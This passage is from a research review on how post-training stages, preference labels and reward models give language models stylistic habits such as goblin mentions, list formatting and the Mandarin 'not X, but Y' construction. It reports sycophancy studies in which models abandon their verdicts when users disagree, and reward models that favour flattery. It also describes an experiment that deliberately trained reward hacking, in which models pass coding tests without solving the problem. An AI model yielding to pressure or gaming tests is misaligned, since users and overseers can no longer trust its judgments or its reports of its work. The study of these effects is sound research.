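|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 42.9 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | −5.2 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

They conclude that the removable part of the style is generally strongest after SFT, with later stages contributing in some kinds of text. This fits most of the Tülu 3 results. Removing the direction after SFT lowered detection by 51 points for student essays, 56 for fiction and 59 for scientific abstracts. For news articles, the drop was larger in the final model (28 points) than after SFT (12 points). The Olmo 3 results conflict with the conclusion, because removing the direction after SFT made the text slightly easier to detect on average. Olmo 3's largest drop was 22 points, for scientific abstracts after DPO.

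The style persisted in Tülu 3 after SFT, even though removing the direction had less effect. Pangram flagged 99% of the final model's texts before the removal and 93% afterwards. Later training may have spread the style across several directions, so that removing one had little effect. These figures indicate when a single direction carries much of the style, but the model may have learned the style at a different stage.

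### Fiction after each stage

Fiction offers a more detailed view because variety is part of good storytelling. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human-written stories at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through. They had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue the stories, then compared the continuations with the original text. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and the figures below cover only those stories.

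The first measure is how unevenly a story's topic shifts. Li and colleagues measured how much each sentence differs in meaning from the one before, then divided the standard deviation of these differences by their average. A story that stays on one subject and then abruptly changes to another scores high. The other two measures use numerical representations of writing style to measure how much the style varies from story to story and how far it is from the human authors' style.

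| Measure | People | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (people = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Post-training also changed the emotional tone, from more dramatic than the human authors' writing to less dramatic. A classifier found conflict in 47% of the base model's sentences and 7.5% of the final model's, compared with about 20% of the human authors'. Neutral sentences rose from 13% in the base model to 45% in the final one, compared with 29% for the human authors.

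Almost all of the change in the table happened by the end of DPO, before the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is harder to tell whether SFT or DPO contributed more. The variation in style between stories fell mostly at SFT. But Li and colleagues also generated five continuations of each opening, and the variation among those five fell only to 83% of the base model's level at SFT, then to about 40% at DPO. The drop at DPO is more trustworthy because the SFT checkpoint and later ones all received the same instructions, while the drop at SFT also includes the effect of switching from a bare story opening to a request.

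Li and colleagues say that their design shows at which training stage the style changes, but not why. One possible cause they consider is that preference annotators reward conventional continuations. In the OLMo families, models or rules chose the preferred answers, so human taste cannot be the direct cause of the drop at DPO. A more plausible cause is the judge model's preferences or the style of the models that wrote the chosen answers.

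This flattening also occurs when people label the preference data. People labelled the preference pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, and the share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from 68% in the base model to 35% in the assistant. For Qwen2.5 32B, it fell from 68% to 39%.

A result from one model may not apply even to a larger model in the same family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor (roughly the number of next words a model treats as plausible) of two OLMo 2 models as they wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. Each size was trained only once, so it is unclear whether size or chance reversed the order.

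Later stages also change habits a model learned earlier. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked behaviours that Tülu 3 learned from particular parts of its SFT data. DPO and reinforcement learning unpredictably strengthened some and weakened others, but generally did not eliminate them. A habit that grows stronger during DPO may therefore have started in the SFT data.

### The effect of different example answers

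Olmo 3 allows a comparison in which the order of the training methods stays the same but the data change. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. They collected 16 answers to each prompt from every checkpoint, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to story writing. They then measured how much the 16 answers differed in meaning and reported each loss of diversity as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

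| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Nearly all of the Think version's loss came at SFT, while the Instruct version also lost a good deal at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the composition of the data. The example answers for Think came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources.

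The evidence for this explanation is stronger than the table shows, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think version after SFT rather than from the base model. That version had only 38% of the original diversity left, and training on the broader examples raised this to 62%. SFT therefore reduced diversity with one set of examples and partly restored it with another. However, the two sets differ in more than the number of sources, since the Instruct examples also leave out the reasoning traces and include calls to external tools.

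DPO also affected the two models differently, removing about 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity but only about a tenth of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues believe Think had already lost so much diversity that DPO had little left to remove. But the preference data also differed, since only Instruct's included some pairs labelled by a GPT judge, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

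Six further checkpoints went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. On average they kept 93% of the base model's diversity, which shows that reinforcement learning need not make answers uniform. They were also much weaker assistants, solving between 50% and 61% of a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 93% for Think.

A model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers, so a loss of diversity is not always a fault. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

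This kind of uniformity is also different from a verbal tic. When the Think model wrote stories, its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so it was telling much the same story in different words. Measuring diversity of meaning can therefore fail to detect a tic. Counting distinct phrases may also fail, because one overused word hardly affects the total.

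In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) avoided this problem by tracing particular words back to the training data. They asked each of four current models, including the Think version of Olmo 3 7B, for a story 5,000 times without specifying a subject. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 such words appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

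Olmo 3's training data contain far fewer of these words than the generated stories do. "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 4 in fiction from the pretraining text and 53 in stories from the post-training data. At least one of the 11 words appears in 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% of those in the DPO data and 10.9% of those in the reinforcement learning data.

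The rising percentages point to preference training as a possible cause, but the SFT data still supply more of the stories with these words (2,092, compared with 548 from the DPO data) because they contain many more stories overall. The evidence is also limited because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answer in each preference pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the preference labels do not train the model to favour lighthouses.

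The comparison with the generated stories is also imperfect. Many of the training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, who already have names, while the prompt "Write a story" allows any name, including Elias. This difference in requests may explain some of the apparent amplification.

### Sycophancy as a comparison

The largest study of this kind concerns sycophancy and separates the strength of the tendency from the situations in which it appears. Huang and Cai showed models short accounts of people's actions, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They inserted a verdict on the action, "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had already given it. A user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a verdict again. They measured yielding as how much more likely the model was to change its verdict after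 disagreement than after a neutral remark.

Across the 741 checkpoints, most models already yielded before post-training, and later training raised the average in some cases and lowered it in others. The median size of the change from base model to finished assistant was only 0.11 on this scale. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that sycophancy was already close to its final level at the SFT stage.

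A habit that exists before post-training may come from instruction data rather than ordinary web text. In Olmo 3 7B, yielding jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when the developers added instruction data to the text. In Apertus 8B, another open model, yielding stayed low until SFT and then rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Comparing only the base and SFT versions of Olmo 3 would miss the effect of the instruction data added in midtraining.

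Which questions a model yields on depends much more on its own post-training. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in finished models from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for verdicts that the models change even without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from its DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from another assistant built on the same Llama base removed only 19%. The DPO checkpoint has an advantage because little training separates it from the final model, but the other assistant's weak result shows that a shared base does not determine the pattern.

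Two models trained from the same base can diverge widely, as the cookie story shows. When the user disagreed, the probability that Hermes 3 changed its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94, compared with a rise from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's own assistant.

Style could follow the same pattern, in which a general tendency to use metaphors appears early and later training determines whether they involve goblins. These studies did not test this. Llama 3.1 8B would be a convenient place to start, because Meta's assistant and Tülu 3 are both built on it, but people labelled the preference pairs for Meta's assistant and GPT-4o labelled those for Tülu 3. However, the two assistants also learned from different example answers, so a difference in their metaphors would not by itself show that the labellers caused it.

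## Audits of preference data and reward models

An audit examines preference labels and reward models directly to see whether they favour a stylistic habit, and it doesn't require training a new language model. Comparing checkpoints can show that the habit grew during preference training, but not whether the labels or the reward model favoured it.

The auditor first defines a feature precisely enough to detect it, such as any mention of a goblin. The auditor then finds training pairs in which only one answer has the feature and counts how often that answer was chosen. Next, the auditor writes counterfactual pairs and has the reward model score both versions. Finally, new people judge the same counterfactual pairs.

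Suppose that each comparison covers 1,000 pairs. These invented results would point to different origins for a reward model's liking for goblins:

| Origin | Training pairs where the goblin answer won | Goblin wins the reward model predicts | Goblin wins among new judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like goblins | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| The reward model exaggerates a slight liking | 550 | 750 | 550 |
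| The liking comes from outside the labels | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| Goblins appeared in better answers | 600 | 600 | 500 |

If a reward model favors a feature that the labels don't, the bias may come from the language model it was built on, since Christian and colleagues found signs that reward models inherit quirks from their base models. In the last row, people who see equal content don't care about goblins, but the reward model has learned to treat them as a sign of quality.

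The predicted wins come from converting each reward gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. Counting which version scores higher can mislead. If people choose the goblin version 52.4% of the time in every pair, a reward model that matches this preference exactly scores it slightly higher in every pair. The goblin version then wins all 1,000 pairs by count, even though people prefer it only slightly.

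### Lists, jargon and flattery in English answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, carried out all these steps for five features, with 100 questions for each: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In one example, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version uses the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis".

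Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer to add the feature being tested, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions because rewriting can also change an answer in other ways, which would make a comparison with the original unfair.

Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the pairs, and three commercial models also judged them. Three people judged each pair, with the majority taken as the human verdict. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of cases and the longer one in 60.1%. Averaged over the five features, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

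Raters and reward models fairly clearly share a preference for lists, although the models' 89.5% rate of preferring them looks like the worst bias. People liked the lists about as much, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 13% of these pairs. The training labels also favor structure. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time.

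In the training pairs, an answer with jargon beat one without it only 54.4% of the time. The new judges favoured jargon less than the training labels did, and much less than the reward models, whose choices conflicted with theirs on more than half of the pairs. One plausible explanation is that answers with technical terms were often better in other ways, and the reward models learned to reward the terms themselves.

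Across all five features, the average correlation between a feature and the verdict was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. On average, then, people slightly disliked the added features, while the models favored them. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, which understates the difference because the correlations have opposite signs.

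The conflict rate overstates reward models' errors, however, because it only counts which version scored higher. A reward model that exactly matched people's 52.4% preference for the goblin version would score that version higher every time. A majority of three people would pick it 53.6% of the time, so the model would conflict with them on 46.4% of pairs. Only rates above 50%, such as those for jargon and vagueness, are hard to explain this way, and with 100 pairs per feature, even those have a margin of error of about 10 points.

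On the sycophancy questions, which all expressed an opinion, people chose the flattering version about half of the time, reward models somewhat less often, and AI judges about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced people with an AI judge would have rewarded flattery more on these questions.

It is also unclear how many of the training labels came from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the winning answers "human-chosen", but the four reward models were trained on Skywork, a collection of several datasets. One of these datasets, OffsetBias, contains deliberately flawed answers written to serve as the rejected ones, so an answer could be rejected there without any rater disliking its style.

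To test whether different data would change the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Fine-tuning on these pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, lowered the models' average conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

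The treatment increased conflict for the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured either feature more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely because the answer with the feature is the rejected one in every new pair, even where people would have welcomed a list. The experiment shows that labels can change a reward model's preferences, but not that the original labels created them.

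### Style and the size of the reward model

If reward models exaggerate style because it is an easy shortcut, larger models trained on more data should do so less. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for this in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the chosen one.

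With more data, all the models became better at spotting planted errors and well-written answers that missed the point. Larger models also improved on more of the tests with a verifiable answer. Scores on tests of subjective preference showed no such trend. Wang and colleagues report that their models became more neutral about style as they scaled up, but some subjective tests reward longer or richer answers, so a more neutral model scores lower on them.

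This fits the shortcut explanation, but forum voters may simply reward style less than chatbot users do. The preferences these models learned also carried over to very different material. In a smaller trial, a model trained only on votes about mathematics predicted Chatbot Arena users' choices as well as one trained on all of StackExchange (62.9% and 62.8%). If style preferences carry over as easily, a bias in one part of the preference data could affect answers on unrelated subjects.

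### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

*Not X, but When* traces a narrower feature than length or jargon, the Mandarin verbal tic *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), from commercial models' answers to preference data. Readers of English know its counterpart, "It's not X, it's Y", as a sign of AI writing.

Five commercial models answered 1,061 Chinese prompts and used the construction 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters. The rate in a collection of human-written texts was 0.94, so the models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often. The human rate comes from different prompts and only 38 occurrences, but sampling error alone would put it between about 0.7 and 1.3, still well below the lowest model's rate.

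Even when a model uses "not X, but Y" at a high rate, some of the uses are helpful. The sentence "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but the disk" helps a user who has just replaced the CPU and seen no improvement. *Not X, but When* calls the same sentence "unlicensed" if nobody has suggested the CPU, and "redundant" if the answer has already ruled the CPU out. It groups both kinds as "optional". Of 307 uses by the models, 52.8% were optional and 1.3% were wrong. Of 33 uses by people, 33.3% were optional.

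An AI model made these classifications, and the authors then audited those of the commercial models' uses. Two people with training in linguistics also classified 100 cases, and agreed on 77. The paper gives their agreement beyond chance as κ = 0.077, which would be close to none, yet calls it moderate. The figure is probably a misprint. If both people used the categories about as often as the AI model did, they would agree on 49% of cases by chance, and κ would be

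(0.77 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.55,

which does count as moderate.

The researchers edited the answers to test whether reward models favour the construction. One version reverses the order ("the disk, not the CPU") and another keeps only the positive claim ("the disk"). Where the construction was optional, three of five reward models preferred the original to the reversed version in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. But the original and reversed versions both reject an alternative, so this result reflects word order and cannot show that a reward model likes unnecessary rejections.

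Comparing the original with a version that states only the positive claim addresses the question more directly. The table gives the original's wins, losses and ties in pairs where both versions had received the same general quality scores. It includes both necessary and optional uses.

| Reward model | Against "Y, not X" | Against Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36–10–11 | 39–18–2 |
| Skywork | 30–11–26 | 36–16–19 |
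| OffsetBias | 38–14–5 | 29–26–4 |
| ArmoRM | 24–20–13 | 38–17–4 |
| InternLM2 | 16–28–23 | 28–24–19 |

FsfairX and Skywork scored the original higher in both tests. OffsetBias's scores depended on the order but hardly on the rejection, and ArmoRM's showed the opposite pattern. These results also call for caution because the version with the full construction was always the untouched original and the others were always edits, so any clumsiness in the editing would inflate the apparent preference for the tic. The double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* would have removed this advantage, as would adding the construction to answers without it.

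Two AI judges compared model-written sentences that reject one claim and assert another with versions that keep only the assertion. When the context gave no reason for the rejection, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the originals an average score of 0.63 and GPT-6.1-sol gave them 0.52, where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original. Neither judge preferred the originals more strongly when the context called for the rejection. In one case, a text about Lionel Messi's World Cup title, the model had rejected a view that nobody held. One judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately.

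The labels in the preference data are much weaker evidence than the published percentages suggest. In Tülu 3's data, the construction appeared in 14.7% more chosen answers than rejected ones, but the counts were only 86 and 75 in about 272,000 pairs. In OLMo 2's data, the excess was 26.5%, from counts of 253 and 200 in about 377,000 pairs. A split at least as uneven as Tülu 3's would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The OLMo 2 split is less likely to be chance, but the excess nearly disappears after adjusting for the answers' length and share of Chinese text. With that adjustment, answers containing the construction had 0.95 times the odds of being chosen in Tülu 3 and 1.04 times the odds in OLMo 2, and both confidence intervals include 1.

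Even a clear excess would not have implicated human raters, because AI judges labelled most of these pairs.

The construction's density rose from base model to SFT in all five open model families, and rose again at DPO in both families with a DPO checkpoint. In those two families, DPO added more uses per 10,000 characters (0.15 and 0.12) than SFT did (0.02 and 0.08). Leaving out answers that hit the length limit turns OLMo 2's increase at SFT into a decrease.

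If the labels did not favour the Mandarin construction, something else must explain the rise at DPO. The labels may have favoured the English form, which the study did not count, and the model may have carried the habit into Mandarin. They may also have favoured a more emphatic style in general. *Not X, but When* describes its evidence on training as observational and proposes a controlled test that would retrain a model from the same SFT checkpoint after editing the preference pairs that contain the construction. The study also has no new human judgments of the edited pairs, so it can't show whether readers share the evaluators' preferences.

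### Searching for features that nobody has named

These audits start with a feature that someone already suspects, but several newer methods search for features instead. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents another model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers then infer what each feature means from the texts that activate it.

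In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, using some 32,000 features at each of six layers. The model gave much lower scores to text containing web addresses. It also rewarded politeness so much that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a statement about the capital of France raised the score.

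A reader then checked the training data, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic known as HH-RLHF. In 940 pairs only the rejected answer contained "https://", and in 199 only the chosen one did. When only one answer had a link, that answer was rejected 83% of the time, so the labels are an obvious source of the reward model's penalty on links. Raters may have rejected these answers with good reason, because chatbots of that period often invented web addresses, but a reward model that penalizes every link also penalizes real ones.

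*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a few features.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) applies the same technique to preference data. An autoencoder learns how the two answers in a pair typically differ, and a language model describes each difference in words. A regression then estimates how much each difference changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held fixed. With only 32 features per dataset, about four of them active in any pair, the method achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

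The measured preferences vary widely between groups. On Reddit, informal language or slang raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 7 percentage points. Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature compared. Flippant jokes made answers more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer who attributes a model's playful habit to human feedback therefore has to specify which people gave that feedback.

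Such correlations can also mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs of answers and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, as when a beginner asked for help building a website.

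A language model can also propose the biases. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) used one to turn preference data into a list of readable principles. Movva and colleagues compared this method with the autoencoder on five datasets, and found that 28 of its 50 leading features helped to predict people's choices, compared with 43 of 50 for the autoencoder. The principles also tended to be general, such as answering a question directly.

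*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to propose biases and then tests each one. One model looks at sampled answers with their scores and suggests features that might raise the score. Other models write counterfactual pairs of answers, with and without each feature. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but make answers worse according to an AI judge, then varies them and repeats the test. In Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, it found biases in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of 17 candidate biases held up on new data. One unusual bias was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics.

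They also tested familiar features and found that the effect on the reward model's score depends on the request. Across a broad mix of prompts, lists made almost no difference (+0.02). For household how-to questions, lists added 2.30 points, which corresponds to a 91% chance of being preferred. Emojis lowered the score in both cases. An audit that averages over all prompts could therefore miss a strong bias in one kind of conversation.

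In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a language model to write grading criteria that make an AI judge agree with a reward model as often as possible. They compared a reward model fitted to the preferences of people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users with one fitted to the preferences of experts on OpenAI's policies. The first favoured a confident, affirmative tone and answers that accept the user's premise. The second favoured short, direct answers and penalized excessive validation. The two groups had also seen different prompts and answers, so taste doesn't account for all of the difference.

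*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The reward models also favoured the styles of particular language models, which is one way that a tic could pass from one developer's model to another's. The paper proposes a way to reshape the scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six likely biases, including a preference for polished or prestigious language, from just 50 scored pairs.

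### Whether a search would have found the goblins

OpenAI published its method for describing reward models in March 2026, the same month it retired the Nerdy personality. It compared rollouts with and without goblins only after people had noticed the words, and it does not mention any automatic search that detected them first.

The methods that produce short descriptions would probably have missed the references to creatures. If 1% of answers mention goblins, then about 2% of pairs contain exactly one answer that does. A marking criterion about goblins could affect the judge's choice only in those pairs. If the judge would otherwise guess there, the criterion could raise its overall agreement with the reward model by at most 1 percentage point. A criterion about tone applies to far more pairs, so a short list would include it instead. An autoencoder with 32 features has the same problem.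 It might well reveal a preference for playful language, which would be a useful warning, but a developer who wanted a playful personality would welcome that result.

A language model that proposes biases can work at a finer level, but it has to see an example. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted biases and checked how often the proposals included them. The search worked best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many did not, and it often missed features that were rare or almost universal. It found triple spacing by luck, after a typing error in one sampled answer led to proposals about doubled words and then about extra spaces. A single answer mentioning a goblin might also have been enough, provided that the auditors had used the Nerdy prompt, since the suspect reward applied only there.

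A cruder method might do better with rare words. Developers could test whether each word in the rollouts appears more often in the higher-scoring half. With 50,000 words to test, each would need a p-value of about one in a million to avoid false alarms. If 1% of rollouts contained "goblin" and 60% of those were in the higher-scoring half, developers would need about 60,000 rollouts, including 600 with the word, to detect the difference. If the share were 52.4%, they would need about a million rollouts. The scan would also flag every other word typical of high-scoring answers, so someone would still have to read the list and decide that "goblin" was out of place.

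## Controlled training experiments that induce a stylistic habit

In a controlled training experiment, researchers train two models in the same way except for one deliberate change, such as a few hundred extra preference labels. Any difference in the models' style must then come from that change or from chance differences between runs. Controlled experiments are therefore the strongest design for establishing a cause. An audit can show that preference labels or a reward model favour mentions of goblins, but not how the trained model would have written without that preference.

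### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added a formatting preference to the labels and traced its effect on a reward model and then on trained assistants. They started from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, and removed every example that contained the format they were testing. They then added a small number of counterfactual pairs, each pairing an answer that used bold text or a list with a copy without that formatting. They marked the formatted version as the winner in every pair, without consulting a rater or AI judge.

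They trained a reward model on each mixture and had it score 200 new counterfactual pairs for each format. An unbiased reward model would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Share of planted pairs | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

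Each figure has a margin of error of up to 7 points, but the overall effect is far too large to be chance. A 0.7% share was at most about 500 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues later used the same kind of pair for the opposite purpose and reduced reward models' preference for jargon and vagueness.

Mislabeling 1% of a dataset won't necessarily bias a reward model. In the experiment, no other examples of the format remained, so the planted pairs were the only direct evidence about it, and the formatted answer won in all of them. An ordinary dataset contains thousands of other pairs with lists, and the plain version wins some of them, which would weaken the effect of the planted pairs. A rare word is closer to the experiment. If only 500 pairs in a dataset mention goblins and the goblin answer wins nearly all of them, the reward model has little evidence against favoring goblins.

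Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train assistants. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers used DPO to train the assistant on these best and worst answers. Formatting became more common with every reward model, even the one without planted pairs, but the planted pairs increased it further. For instance, a reward model trained on extra pairs favoring bold led to more bold text. The reward models differed only in the planted pairs, so the comparison between them is controlled.

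A second experiment compared training methods. It started from an SFT model that hardly ever used bold text, and every run used the reward model with both planted preferences.

| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% |

The three rounds together used as many prompts as the single round, but each started from the previous round's model and scored fresh answers. This gives a rough test of the theory that repeated rounds multiply a habit's odds. The single round raised the odds of bold text about twelvefold, and the first of the three shorter rounds had a similar effect. If the next two had done the same, bold text would have reached 86% of answers, but the habit compounded much more slowly.

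This second experiment can't show how much the planted pairs contributed, because none of the runs used a reward model trained without them. Zhang and colleagues also measured a model that another group had trained from the same starting point, with more preference data and no planted pairs. It used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. Ordinary preference data can therefore produce at least as much bold text as a deliberately biased set.

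### Goblins under fifteen system prompts

OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins under one personality, but goblins also appeared in answers outside that personality. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread and used goblins as one of its test cases.

To make the training examples, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer up to 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Its instructions described it as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and required it to always include a goblin. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, it cited the ancient wisdom of the goblins. The researchers kept only the answers that mentioned goblins and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The experiment therefore concerns how a habit spreads once a model has it. It involved no preference labels, so it can't show whether raters prefer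 answers that mention goblins.

The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same goblin answers, changing only the system prompt. They used 15 prompts, such as one for a merchant and one for an angel. They then repeated the process for sycophancy, shorter reasoning, and reward hacking (here, passing a coding test without solving the problem), which brought the total to 120 models.

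The researchers calculated each model's "narrowness", which is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts. For example, a model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 50% under others has a narrowness of 10 points. A high narrowness means that the habit stayed confined to the training prompt.

How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When Qwen was trained on the goblin answers under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others. For Llama, the rates were 60.1% and 50.5%. But when the training prompt described a nerdy, playful mentor, closely resembling OpenAI's Nerdy personality, the gap between the two rates was 61.9 points, so the habit was largely confined to that prompt.

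Zhao and colleagues explain the difference with a "persona hierarchy", in which a model's default persona, the assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, also influences how it plays every other role. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes what all the roles share, so the habit appears everywhere, whereas training under a more distant prompt mainly changes the behaviour tied to that prompt.

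To measure closeness, Zhao and colleagues placed each system prompt before 10,000 web texts, averaged the model's activations at the end of the input, and compared this average with the one obtained without a system prompt. They did this before any fine-tuning, so the goblin training could not have affected the distances. Prompts further from the default produced narrower habits, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Each figure is an average across the four behaviours, including the goblin habit. Distance leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained for Qwen and two-thirds for Llama, and the researchers caution that it predicts only which prompts will confine a habit more than others.

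### Changing how far the habit spreads

A correlation between distance and narrowness could have another cause, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They first trained the model to respond to web texts under the playful prompt as it did with no prompt, then taught it the behaviours. The table gives the results.

| | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
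|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment first | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful prompt aligned with default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |

Sycophancy and reward hacking became much less confined, as the theory predicts. Goblins fit the theory less well, because the alignment removed 94% of the distance but narrowness fell by only about a sixth. Something other than this distance must have kept most of the goblins under the playful prompt. Perhaps a link between a particular word and a particular prompt is easy to learn, while sycophancy draws on more general behaviour.

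In the experiment with the most striking result, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained it on the goblin answers again with one. Average narrowness was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 after the second stage alone. But the underlying rates, averaged over three second-stage prompts, show that this difference exaggerates how much the earlier training affected later learning.

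| Goblin training | Goblins under the second-stage prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Most of the goblin mentions under other prompts were already present after the first stage. But the second stage raised the rate by another 21.6 points under prompts it never used, whereas the second stage alone left that rate at 0.4%. The earlier training therefore made the later habit spread, and it could do so even when the two stages taught different habits. Sycophancy training was less confined if the model had previously learned to mention goblins, with narrowness falling from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

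Zhao and colleagues also devised a way to confine a habit, which they call persona-preserving regularization. Ordinary SFT places no limit on how the model changes under prompts that don't appear in training. Their method adds a penalty for changes to the answers it gives without a system prompt:

total loss = loss on the goblin examples + KL(original model ‖ trained model, no system prompt).

The KL term measures drift as it does in preference training, but it applies to the default prompt instead of the prompt used to teach the habit. With this penalty, training under "You are a helpful assistant" still taught the habit, and goblins appeared in 61.0% of Qwen's answers and 64.0% of Llama's with that prompt. Under other prompts, the penalty cut the rate from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% for Llama, even though it covered only the default prompt.

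A simpler version worked slightly better. The original model answers prompts without a system prompt, and these answers go into the training set alongside the goblin examples. The training set then covers both when to mention goblins and when to write normally.

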